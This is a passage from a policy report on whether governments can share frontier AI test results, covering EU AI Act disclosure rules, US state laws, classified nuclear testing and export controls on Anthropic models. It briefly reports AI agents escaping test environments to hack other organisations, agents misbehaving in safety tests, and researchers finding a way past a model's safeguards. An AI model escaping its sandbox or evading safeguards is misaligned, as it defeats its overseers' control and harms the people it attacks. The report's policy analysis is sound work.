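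The threat returned in a milder form in September, when Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on safety controls. They wrote that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). In December the companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the month (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). The pledges are still voluntary and concern the companies' own controls, audits and boards. They don't give CAISI any more freedom to tell allies what it finds, but they suggest that companies will accept some outside scrutiny when they think a law might follow.

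Britain has less leverage than the United States over American developers. It is a smaller customer, and Parliament would find it hard to make an American company submit a model not yet offered in Britain. An American developer also has to consider its own government's wishes, such as Washington's reported request to stop giving AISI new models. AISI's main bargaining strength is probably the quality of its testing.

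In the hypothetical case, AISI's leverage would be of little use in the final week. The British government could not pass a law in time, and a threat to cancel contracts might only make the company's lawyers more cautious. Governments have a better chance of changing the terms when they negotiate or renew an agreement, as CAISI did before May 2026. An institute could then ask for a deadline on consent requests and an exception for urgent danger.

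## What can a regulator share when the law compels disclosure?

AISI and CAISI learn about unreleased models because developers agree to share information with them, so a developer can negotiate who else finds out. The European Union's AI Act instead lets the European Commission order a developer to hand over information without the Commission first agreeing to a confidentiality clause. The Act itself sets out what the Commission must keep secret and which foreign authorities it may tell.

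### What the Commission can demand

The powers apply to general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, which can do many kinds of task. The European Commission's AI Office enforces the rules for these models. According to its *Article 91* page, the Commission may request the technical documents that the Act requires developers to draw up, and anything else it needs to judge whether they comply.

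Article 92 lets the AI Office access a model and run its own evaluation if the documents are not enough to judge compliance, or to investigate a "systemic risk", roughly a large-scale danger from the most capable models. According to the European Commission's *Article 92* page, the Commission can also appoint outside experts to do the testing and fine a developer that refuses access.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (July 2026) allows the Commission to ask for a model's weights, the infrastructure that hosts the model and every level of access that the developer's own employees have. The Commission may also make the developer switch off logging that would record what the testers do. On paper, it can get much deeper access than AISI usually asks for.

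### How the Commission has used its powers

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know how developers of the most advanced models prevent model theft and monitor use after release. It also asked how much access they give outside evaluators. A developer that ignores a request can expect a second one and then a fine, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The maximum fine for breaking the AI Act's rules is 3% of annual turnover.

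OpenAI and Anthropic received requests about incidents in the summer, when their AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other organisations. Both companies had already volunteered documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient, according to a Euronews report cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission asked both companies for more information, including how many incidents there had been and whether newer models are harder to monitor.

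As of 6 December, the Commission had "only sent requests for information" to OpenAI and Anthropic and was assessing their replies. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open in December or January. There is no public record of an evaluation under Article 92. In November, an open letter summarised by Uuk urged EU leaders to follow up the requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines. The Commission may therefore now hold many confidential documents, but it probably has no test records of its own from compelled access.

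The powers may also not cover unreleased models. In Osborne Clarke's *AI Act EN Omnibus Redline*, the Act "does not apply to any research, testing or development activity" on a model before it goes on the market. Lawyers told Euronews that this excludes the summer's two incidents, since both happened during testing. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks. The July regulation gives the Commission's side some support, because it allows urgent orders that keep a model off the market, which would make little sense if the Commission could never act before release.

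If the lawyers are right, the Commission can compel access only to models already released to the public, while AISI sees models before release by agreement. The Commission could still learn things that customers can't, such as how a released model behaves without its safeguards. But it would have fewer of the early warnings that other governments most want.

### When the Commission may tell another country

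Article 78 requires the Commission, national authorities and everyone else who helps apply the Act to keep what they learn confidential. This covers trade secrets, source code and national security interests, among other things (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 78*). Officials may request only the data they strictly need, and must delete it once they no longer need it for its original purpose. The duty to delete can hinder later sharing, just as a return-or-destroy clause in a testing agreement can.

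Paragraph 5 allows the Commission and EU member states to exchange confidential information with countries outside the EU, on these conditions:

- The exchange is necessary.
- It complies with any relevant international and trade agreements.
- The recipient is a "regulatory authority" of the other country.
- The two sides have a confidentiality arrangement, alone or with others, that guarantees an adequate level of confidentiality.

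The list does not include the developer's consent. Paragraph 5 also does not oblige the Commission to share anything, so a developer could still try to persuade it not to.

The University of Oxford Faculty of Law (2025) published a post criticising the Act for failing to distinguish public disclosure from confidential disclosure to regulators. The criticism seems less justified for paragraph 5, which treats a confidential exchange with a foreign regulator as a separate case.

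Suppose that the AI Office, rather than AISI, had discovered that a model could break into water-treatment software, and that the model was already on sale in Europe. The office could warn Canada without the company's permission. But to include confidential details, it would need a confidentiality arrangement and a Canadian regulator to receive the warning. Without both, it could send only a warning with those details removed.

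Officials might try to rely on paragraph 4 instead. It preserves their rights to exchange information and spread warnings, "including in the context of cross-border cooperation". Read generously, it could cover an urgent message to Canada. But paragraph 4 only protects rights that officials already have under some other rule. "Cross-border" also probably refers to cooperation within the EU, because paragraph 5 deals with countries outside it.

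### Does the Commission have an arrangement for AI?

The Commission does not appear to have announced any confidentiality arrangement for AI that would meet these conditions. The closest thing to one is a November 2024 agreement with Singapore. *Singapore and the European Union Agree to Strengthen Collaboration on AI Safety* (2024), an announcement by Singapore's digital ministry (MDDI), describes plans to exchange information and test general-purpose models together. It does not mention confidentiality, though the agreement itself may.

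Britain and the EU also appear to cooperate without a special channel for confidential information. *EU-UK digital cooperation*, a European Parliament briefing (Niestadt, 2026), mentions a 2024 arrangement between the Commission and Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, to help enforce their laws on online platforms. It also reports that the AI Office and AISI work together, but mentions no equivalent arrangement between them. That could change, since proposals for a wider digital partnership would cover AI (Shepherd, *UK-EU ‘digital partnership’ proposals welcomed by industry stakeholders*, 2026).

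### Is an AI institute a "regulatory authority"?

AISI might not qualify as a "regulatory authority" under Article 78, even if Britain and the EU had an arrangement. The article does not define the term, but its ordinary meaning would exclude a body that only does research and testing. AISI doesn't enforce rules or investigate breaches, and its testing is voluntary, as is CAISI's.

Another EU law makes this reading more plausible. The Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security rules for digital products, has an almost identical clause that permits exchanges with "relevant authorities", according to the text reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman. A court could infer that legislators deliberately chose the narrower word in the AI Act. Or it could decide that the clause exists to keep secrets safe, and that a government testing body can do that as well as a regulator can. While the question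 is untested, a cautious official would probably not share a developer's trade secrets with a testing body that isn't a regulator.

A regulator could receive the information on AISI's behalf, but only if the arrangement allowed onward sharing. This may be easier for Singapore, because its agreement with the EU includes both its communications and media regulator, the Infocomm Media Development Authority, and the university centre that serves as its AI safety institute.

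The Commission could also appoint foreign specialists as experts for an evaluation. They would see the model but could not report back to their own government, since experts have to follow Article 78 too. AISI would be an awkward choice in any case, because it depends on agreements with the companies it would be testing, and the July regulation requires the Commission to consider an expert's contracts with developers over at least the previous 12 months when judging independence.

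### The Oxford proposals for the EU and Britain

In *Looking Ahead*, a policy brief published at Oxford in March 2025, Thurnherr, Uuk and colleagues consider which tasks the AI Office and AISI should share, and sort them into four levels. In "collaboration" the two bodies solve a problem together, and in "coordination" they adjust their work to fit each other's. "Communication" means exchanging information without expecting the other side to act on it, and "separation" means working alone.

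For testing, the brief suggests joint evaluations of models after release, shared tools, regular meetings to interpret results and a clear policy on who evaluates which systems. It also proposes that the two bodies recognise each other's results, but it places evaluations that need sensitive information or special model access under "separation". For incidents, it suggests that the two could build a common registry and tell each other about most reports, but should separately handle highly sensitive ones, such as security breaches at AI companies.

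These divisions are sensible for two bodies that had little experience of working together. The AI Office had not yet carried out any technical evaluations, and has since appointed a lead scientific adviser to support them. A joint test of a public model would improve both sides' methods. But the proposals would not solve the hardest problem, because a finding about an unreleased model would still stay in London unless the developer agreed to send it to Brussels.

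A developer might well refuse to let AISI share its information with the AI Office. Thurnherr and colleagues note that AISI handles companies' proprietary information and that the AI Office is a regulator. A company might be happy for AISI to tell Japan's institute about a weakness but unwilling to let it tell the AI Office, which can fine the company for it.

### American state laws

US state governments have also begun to compel disclosure, though they mostly require reports rather than access to models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Large developers must also send the office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, so California may learn about models that the companies never release.

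Section 22757.13 of California's Business and Professions Code lets the office pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies, but it does not list foreign governments. Before sharing a report, the office must give serious weight to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security. The law also exempts these reports from requests under the state's public records act. CAISI could receive a report because it is part of the federal government, but federal rules would then determine whether CAISI could tell AISI about the report.

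New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect in January 2027. New York will give developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois will also require annual independent audits from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). These duties will give state officials more information to share, but they do not by themselves entitle a foreign institute to see it. An official who wanted to send a confidential report abroad would need permission from elsewhere in state law or from the developer.

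### British plans for statutory testing

Britain has not proposed a law that would give AISI comparable powers. AI minister Kanishka Narayan told Parliament in July 2026 that legislation could eventually be part of the government's approach, but pointed out that AISI already gets early access to the main models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI. eWEEK's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) reports that in August, after agents had misbehaved in AISI's own tests, Narayan still defended the voluntary system but did not rule out a change. A private member's bill to create a central AI authority, introduced in the House of Lords in March 2025, had made no significant progress a year later, according to Niestadt.

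Because there is no government bill, there is no proposed information gateway either. An information gateway is a legal provision that lets a public body disclose otherwise protected information to specified kinds of recipients. Britain would need one if it wanted AISI to compel access and still warn Britain's allies. Laws that force companies to disclose secrets usually restrict what officials can do with them, so a testing law without a gateway could leave AISI less free to share information than a contract with generous sharing terms does now.

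Parliament would have to decide whether the gateway covered only foreign regulators or also institutes like AISI. If it copied the AI Act's wording, AISI could not send a finding even to CAISI, its closest partner, unless CAISI counted as a regulator. Parliament would also have to decide whether a recipient could use the information to punish the developer, and whether the recipient needed AISI's permission to pass it on.

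### Would developers volunteer less?

Legal powers remove developers' veto over sharing, but they may also make developers more careful about what they volunteer. One reason is the July regulation. If the Commission opens formal proceedings, anyone who voluntarily supplied a document is taken to agree that the Commission may show it to the company under investigation or its outside advisers, with protections for business secrets. The supplier can ask for redactions, but the Commission can overrule the supplier's objections if it finds an overriding interest in disclosure. A developer worried about this could provide only the information a request requires.

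The early evidence from Brussels is mixed. Virkkunen told Euractiv that some developers received no requests in August because the Commission was already in close dialogue with them. If talking early spares companies a formal request, they have a reason to do it. But OpenAI and Anthropic volunteered documents about their incidents and still received formal requests. It is too soon to tell whether they or their competitors will volunteer less next time.

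Such caution by companies would hurt AISI more than the Commission, because AISI relies on them to volunteer information it would not know to request, and a statute could not easily compel that. Parliament could reduce the risk by barring the use of test results to impose fines, much as the Frontier Model Forum's members limit shared information to safety and security purposes. The Commission would find it harder to promise the same for results it received from AISI, because its job is to enforce the Act and it could hardly ignore a serious breach.

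## Can the results of classified tests reach other governments?

Some tests of AI models produce state secrets as well as commercial ones. A developer's consent, or a law such as the AI Act, can allow an institute to share the commercial secrets but not the state secrets. The United States can send classified results to a few allies through channels it built for sharing nuclear weapons information and intelligence. Other governments can expect an unclassified summary at most, and they will have trouble checking it.

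### Why a test of a commercial model can be secret

A government may keep its test of a model secret even when the company sells the model to millions of people. Testing whether a model would help someone build a nuclear weapon requires questions about weapons and their correct answers. The answers may be secret, and the questions may be too, because they show which problems experts consider important. Even a model's wrong answer becomes sensitive once an expert marks it wrong, because readers can then tell which ideas to discard.

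Some test results are secret because they reveal weaknesses in a government's own systems. *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (Finley, 2026) reported on tests that Anthropic ran with US intelligence agencies. An anonymous official said Mythos had found weaknesses in highly secure government systems within hours, but had not necessarily been able to exploit them in that time. Senator Mark Warner had told a hearing that the model "broke into almost all of our classified systems". Whichever account is more accurate, a list of those weaknesses would be valuable to a hostile state.

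Other countries may not need the list of weaknesses. If a weakness is in software they also use, a patch protects them without a secret report. The White House order of June 2026 directed the Treasury to form a clearinghouse to check software flaws and coordinate patch distribution.

The same order also directed officials to build a classified process for measuring how well models can hack, with a threshold above which a model gets special treatment. Officials may share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the process because the NSA's director both helps set the testing standard and decides which models qualify, with no outside validation. The paper proposes using federally funded research centres, which already have secure facilities, as independent assessors.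 That would help catch errors, but an ally would still have to trust the assessors unless the NSA let it see the tests.

### Who runs the classified tests

In 2024, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Energy Department that manages the country's nuclear weapons, began trying to get dangerous nuclear information out of Anthropic's models, first Claude 3 Sonnet and later Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic believed this was the first use of a leading model in a top secret environment, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024).

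Anthropic said in the May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 (a report that accompanies a model's release) that it does not run its own tests for nuclear risks or publish NNSA's results. NNSA gives the company only "high-level metrics and guidance". Anthropic therefore probably doesn't have the full results to give to an allied government that asks for them.

The TRAINS Taskforce, which CAISI chairs, connects this work with testing elsewhere in the US government. It began in November 2024 with members from the Defense Department, the NSA, the Energy Department and ten of its laboratories, Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health. It covers nuclear, chemical and biological risks, cyberattacks and conventional weapons, and by May 2026 it had participants from more than ten agencies, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*.

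Slides that NIST (2026) prepared in March list distributing findings to partners in the US national security community as one of the taskforce's goals, but don't mention allies in that context. They name AISI, three developers and a US procurement agency among the bodies that have memoranda with CAISI, and list "confidential sharing of evaluation results" as one thing such memoranda provide. The slides don't separate AISI's terms from the developers', so this is only weak evidence that AISI receives results, and no evidence that it receives classified ones. They also list cyber, chemical and biological tests as CAISI's national security work, which suggests that nuclear testing stays with the Energy Department.

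NIST says CAISI's agreements with developers also allow classified testing. The government is acquiring more places to do it. In June, NNSA (2026) opened its first cloud service with organisation-wide approval to process secret nuclear weapons data. The uses it listed include engineering, simulation and data analysis, but it did not mention testing models for misuse.

It is unclear whether the nuclear tests of Anthropic's models continue. In early 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to phase out the company's technology within six months. The Energy Department was reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic, according to *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* (Salem, 2026).

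### What the secrecy rules require

Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009, sets the ordinary US rules for classifying information. Officials classify information as Confidential, Secret or Top Secret according to how much damage a leak could do. They can classify only information that the government owns, produces or controls, so a commercial model does not become classified just because NNSA tests it, though the record of the test may be classified.

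A person needs three things to read classified test results: a security clearance (official approval after a background check), a signed secrecy agreement and a "need to know", meaning a job that requires that particular information. Even a British official with the highest clearance has no general right to read American results. An American official with authority over foreign disclosure must approve the release, after considering whether the other government will protect the information and what the United States gains by sharing it. Markings on the document then list the countries that may see it, or bar all foreigners.

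Intelligence agencies also apply originator control, the consent rule that the Australia–Canada memorandum lacks. If the NSA gave AISI a finding about a model, AISI could not forward it to Canada without the NSA's consent, even though Canada is a close ally of both. A report that combined American and Australian intelligence would need both governments' agreement. If it also contained a developer's trade secrets, the developer might have to agree too. The rule protects suppliers, but it can delay a warning while officials wait for replies.

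Originator control also benefits allies. The American rules presume that leaking information that a foreign government supplied in confidence would damage US national security. AISI could therefore lend CAISI its private test questions with some assurance that American officials would protect them.

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 puts nuclear weapons information in a separate category, Restricted Data. The category covers the design, manufacture and use of nuclear weapons, the production of special nuclear material, and the use of that material to produce energy. Unlike ordinary information, which becomes secret when an official classifies it, Restricted Data is secret from the moment it exists unless the government has released it.

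The definition of Restricted Data doesn't depend on who produced the information. The US government has argued that it covers what private people work out for themselves, and the courts have never issued a final ruling on this. If a commercial model pieced together a real element of nuclear weapon design from public sources, its answer might be Restricted Data.

The Atomic Energy Act requires a formal agreement for cooperation before Restricted Data can be sent abroad, even if the recipient has a clearance and the two countries are friendly. The president must submit that agreement to Congress. If the information would help the other country improve its nuclear weapons, that country must already have made "substantial progress" in developing them.

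### The channels to allies

Britain has such an agreement, the US–UK Mutual Defence Agreement of 1958, which lets the two countries exchange information on weapon design, defence planning and the nuclear capabilities of potential enemies. It wasn't written with AI in mind, but a finding about whether a model could help an enemy build a weapon probably falls within it. Britain needs American authorisation to pass on what it receives.

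General security agreements cover ordinary classified information. The United States has them with many defence partners, including Japan and South Korea. Each side promises to protect the other's secrets about as carefully as its own, and not to pass them on without consent. These agreements don't oblige either side to send anything, and they don't override the Atomic Energy Act.

The EU signed a similar agreement with the United States in 2007, covering the European Commission and the Council. It agreed another with Britain in 2020, alongside their trade deal. The AI Office is part of the Commission, so it could receive classified test results if it had staff with security clearances and secure systems to hold the results.

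The Five Eyes partnership, which grew out of a 1946 agreement on intercepting communications, has the most practice in sharing intelligence quickly. *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the partnership's members warned in June 2026 that advanced AI could soon speed up both cyberattacks and cyber defence. The joint warning suggests that the members had compared their assessments, but they could have done so without exchanging any test records.

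No government appears to have announced sending an AI test result through the 1958 agreement or the Five Eyes. Outsiders can learn little about the American testing. The NSA's deputy director did not name the companies in the new testing programme, according to DiMolfetta's *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (2026). The administration has also refused to produce key documents about the programme, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

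### "No significant help" in London, Brussels and Nairobi

Suppose NNSA tests an unreleased American model and concludes that it gives "no significant help" to someone trying to build a nuclear weapon. The developer is happy for any government to know, so only the secrecy rules limit who can be told. American officials could prepare three versions of the result.

| Version | London | Brussels | Nairobi |
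|---|---|---|---|
| Full test record, including Restricted Data | Possible under the 1958 agreement | No | No |
| Secret summary with the Restricted Data removed | Possible | Possible under the 2007 agreement | Only with a suitable security arrangement |
| Unclassified summary | Yes | Yes | Yes |

In Britain, the full record would probably go to nuclear specialists at the Ministry of Defence or the Atomic Weapons Establishment, which designs and builds the country's warheads. They could check the grading and judge whether the questions were hard enough. AISI belongs to the science ministry, and most of its staff would have no need to know the details. Cleared AISI staff might receive the conclusion and the specialists' opinion of how far to trust it.

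The European Commission could not receive the full record, because the 2007 agreement does not allow the United States to release Restricted Data. The Commission is not a party to NATO's own agreement on atomic information, which serves the alliance's defence, although most EU countries belong to NATO. The AI Office could learn from the secret summary which broad kinds of task NNSA tried and how close the model came to being useful, but it might find this hard to act on. If it wanted to restrict or fine the developer, the developer would expect to see the evidence, and the AI Office would need American consent to show it.

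Kenya is outside the Five Eyes, and it is unclear whether it has a general security agreement with the United States. The United States could negotiate one, or arrange to share a single document, but it would be unlikely to do so for a reassuring test result, so Kenya would get the unclassified summary.

A worrying result would be harder to share with other governments. If NNSA had found that the model gave significant help, even that finding could be secret, because criminals could learn from it which model to use or steal. An agency that released only its reassuring results would soon reveal the worrying ones too, since outsiders would notice which models it hadn't cleared. Publishing nothing, as with NNSA's tests of Claude, avoids this problem, although neither NNSA nor Anthropic has given that as the reason.

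### How officials make an unclassified summary

To prepare a summary they can share, officials start with a classification guide, which lists secret facts and their classification levels. They remove the questions, the correct answers and the graders' comments, then look for less obvious clues, such as a list of the topics on which the model did best. Facts that are harmless separately may reveal a secret together, so a reviewer also reads the summary as a whole. If the summary might contain Restricted Data, the reviewer must have authority over nuclear information. The developer may also want to check for its own secrets.

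A government that receives only the finding that a model gave "no significant help" cannot check whether the graders were right or the questions were difficult. It may not know whether the model's safeguards were on, how hard the testers tried to get past a refusal, or what they counted as significant.

A one-line summary of a test can be accurate but omit how close the result was to a threshold, as one unclassified trial shows. For the Claude Opus 4 system card, Anthropic compared people planning a hypothetical biological attack with and without the model. Those with the model scored 63% on average, against 25% for those without it, an improvement of about 2.5 times. Anthropic had decided in advance that the risk would be acceptable up to an improvement of 2.8 times. The result was below that threshold, but Anthropic considered it too close to rule out the need for stronger safeguards, and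 released the model with them.

Officials could often redact less from test results before sharing them. The model version, the state of its safeguards, the hours the testers spent and the comparison they used (such as an internet search or a trained physicist) would seldom reveal anything about weapons. With those facts, a foreign institute could at least tell whether the finding applied to the model on sale in its country.

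NNSA has already turned secret knowledge into something outsiders can use. After testing Claude for a year, it gave Anthropic a list of signs that a conversation might concern nuclear weapons, written at a classification level that the company's staff were allowed to see. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier, a program that sorts harmful conversations from harmless ones. Because NNSA could not share its secrets and Anthropic could not share its customers' conversations, Anthropic generated hundreds of artificial prompts and NNSA checked that the classifier had labelled them correctly.

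Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI* reports that the classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts with no false alarms. In real conversations, it wrongly flagged some about news from the Middle East. Anthropic could measure how well the classifier matched NNSA's labels, but it had to trust that NNSA had chosen the right signs to look for.

An ally could use a list like that too. Anthropic planned to share its approach with the Frontier Model Forum, whose *AI-Nuclear Workstream* now works on nuclear threats and tests across the industry. Anthropic's rivals in the Forum may therefore have benefited more in practice from NNSA's testing than most allied governments have.

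### Why biology is more open

Biology has no equivalent of Restricted Data. A government can classify a particular finding, such as a gap in its defences against an attack, but much of the sensitive knowledge is already in textbooks and journals. In 2011 an American advisory board recommended withholding details of two studies in which researchers had made bird flu spread more easily between ferrets. The board reversed its advice the next year, and journals published both studies.

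Developers' reports give less detail on nuclear risk than on biological risk. The Claude Opus 4 system card, for example, has one paragraph on nuclear risk and many pages on biology, with methods, thresholds and scores. Anthropic relied partly on analysis by the UK's AISI and its American counterpart for chemical risks, but the only government body it names for nuclear testing is the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA).

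Outsiders can therefore challenge a biological finding. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 fell short of the company's higher danger level for new chemical and biological weapons, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination* publicly examined Anthropic's case for the next version and urged the company to develop new tests with third parties and commission independent risk assessments. Reviewing NNSA's tests in the same way would require access to secret data.

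Some biology test results are still confidential. Anthropic withholds certain scores and thresholds from the public but gives its complete assessment to its outside testing partners. CAISI published its biology findings on Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024 but has since stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). So a contract or an official's caution is more likely than a secrecy law to keep biology results from another government, and a developer or an institute can make an exception.

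### Why the Network is a poor channel for secrets

Only four of the Network's ten members belong to the Five Eyes intelligence alliance. The EU's seat represents 27 countries. Several members' institutes belong to civilian ministries, and Singapore's is at a university, so many of their staff may have no clearance. The Network has no published agreement on protecting classified information. If members relied on bilateral agreements instead, they would need 45 to cover every pair.

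Anything sent to all ten members of the Network has to be suitable for the member with the least access to secrets, so the Network would receive the American nuclear result only as the short summary that Kenya received. The United States could send fuller versions to selected members, but it can already do that through its own channels, with people who have handled secrets together for decades. The Network is better suited to agreeing on what an unclassified summary should contain, so that members outside those channels can judge how much weight to give it.

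## When is foreign access to a model an export?

US export controls may apply to a test result even when it is unclassified and the developer is willing to share it. The controls cover information as well as goods, so emailing a file abroad or showing it to a foreign visitor can be an export. Sending a model's weights abroad is clearly an export. Until June 2026, the US government had long held that using a model that stays on an American server was not an export. The Commerce Department then demanded a licence before any foreigner could use two of Anthropic's models, and Anthropic switched both off worldwide. Commerce withdrew the demand 18 days later, leaving its legal basis unsettled.

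### How the rules treat information

The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) are the main US rules for items with both civilian and military uses. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, administers them. Sending an item out of the United States is an export, including software or technical information sent electronically. Sending it on from one foreign country to another is a re-export. If CAISI gave AISI controlled source code, AISI would have to follow US re-export rules to forward it to Canada.

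A deemed export is the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States. The rules treat the release as an export to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains. Showing controlled source code to a British official in a San Francisco office would therefore be an export to Britain. If AISI later showed the code to a French colleague in London, that would be a deemed re-export to France. Permanent residents of the United States don't count as foreign, but foreign governments and their agencies do.

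"Technology" in these rules means information needed to develop, produce or use something. Software can be source code (the instructions a programmer writes) or object code (the version a computer runs). Sending either abroad is an export, but of the two, only source code can be the subject of a deemed export.

Many exports need no licence. An exporter looks up the item on the Commerce Control List, where each entry has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN), and then checks the destination. Unlisted items can usually go to an ally without a licence, unless BIS has restricted the recipient or the intended use. The rules do not cover published information.

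### Sending weights abroad

Model weights fit these rules best, because the recipient gets a working copy it can keep. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, calls them "the actual technology item itself". Copying an American model's weights to a server in London would be an export even if the developer owned the server. Whether that export would need a licence is a separate question, and the answer has changed over time.

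In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which mainly limited exports of advanced chips. It also created ECCN 4E091, an entry for the weights of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Models with openly published weights were exempt. A provision on foreign-made items extended the rule to some weights produced abroad.

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, according to GAO, the US Congress's audit office. Two days before the deadline, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule. Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* reports that the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told enforcement officials not to apply it. But the rule was still in the Code of Federal Regulations in mid-2026, according to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid Year Update* (2026), so ECCN 4E091 was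 technically law, although nobody enforced it.

BIS formally removed the entry on 19 November 2026 through an interim final rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). BIS also deleted the definition of "model weights", the licence requirement and the provision on foreign-made weights, according to Gayed's *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (2026). The rule is interim because BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027, but the removal is already in force.

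As of December 2026, a developer could probably send weights to AISI without a licence, unless the weights fell under another entry or BIS had told the developer it needed one. Singapore's institute might find it harder to run the model than to receive it, because the November rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Singapore, with an exclusion for companies headquartered in the United States.

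### Sending technical details and test results

A developer's source code, training methods and safeguard designs are software or technology, and explaining them over the phone can be an export too. But the control list has no general entry for knowledge about how to train an AI model. A developer could therefore probably describe most of its methods to an ally without a licence, except for details that fall under another entry, such as those about a controlled military or biological use.

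Brief test results are easier still to send. A score, or a statement that a model performed worse than human experts, doesn't give anyone the information needed to build something. It is less clear whether a full test record can be sent, because it may include the model's answers. The export control list covers technology for producing certain dangerous pathogens, so an answer with detailed production steps might be controlled, particularly if it added something to the published literature.

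For cyber tests, the list covers technology for developing "intrusion software", which gets past a computer's defences. But it exempts vulnerability disclosure and responses to cyber incidents. A warning to Canada about a flaw in its water-treatment software would probably be exempt if it contained what Canada needed to fix the flaw. A large collection of attack methods sent to help another institute improve its tests might not qualify.

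### Letting a foreign official query a model

An AISI researcher who sends prompts to a model in Virginia gets answers back, but the weights stay there. Under BIS's earlier published advice, this was not an export. Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) summarises that advice as letting a company give foreigners use of commercial software on an American server if they could not download it and did not receive code, a licence key or controlled technology.

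If a model's answer contained controlled technology, the answer could be an export even though using the model was not. This matters for an institute because a tester using a model with reduced safeguards is more likely than an ordinary customer to get such an answer.

The November 2026 rule also concerns remote access, but to computing power. It requires a licence to export advanced chips if the exporter knows they will go into a data centre that provides large amounts of computing to companies headquartered in Macau, China or other countries under a US arms embargo. BIS (2026) presented it as a way to stop such companies using chips abroad that they could not import. According to Wiley Rein, the rule narrows BIS's earlier position without entirely overturning it. The rule does not seem to affect an allied official querying a model.

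### The order of June 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026. They were the same underlying model, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. Fable was for general use, while Mythos had some safeguards lifted and went to a limited group.

Amazon researchers then found a way past Fable's safeguards, and the government learned of it. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said this enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". According to Sacks, officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and the company refused.

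On 12 June, Anthropic received an "is informed" letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. BIS uses these letters to tell a company privately that it needs a licence for particular exports. The requirement takes effect at once, without public consultation. HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026) notes that BIS had sent such letters to the chipmaker Nvidia about sales to China.

Lutnick required Anthropic to apply for a licence before exporting either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to the text quoted in News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026). The order included deemed exports, so it covered access by Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain the models, according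 to a Reuters story published in the Miami Herald as *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*.

Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). It could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. Anthropic disputed the danger in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The company had seen a demonstration in which the technique found a few minor, previously known flaws, and it believed other public models could find them too.

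The government may have had other reasons. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, mentions reporting that officials feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. That reporting relied on one source, and Anthropic said nobody had raised the issue with the company.

After two weeks of talks, Lutnick sent a second letter on 26 June. It allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to organisations listed in an annex and to their foreign employees, and to let its own foreign staff use the model again. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Lutnick had considered "diversion risks" and found the safeguards appropriate. The letter did not relax the licence requirement for Fable 5. On 30 June a third letter ended the requirement for both models, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls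 on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

### Did Commerce have the power?

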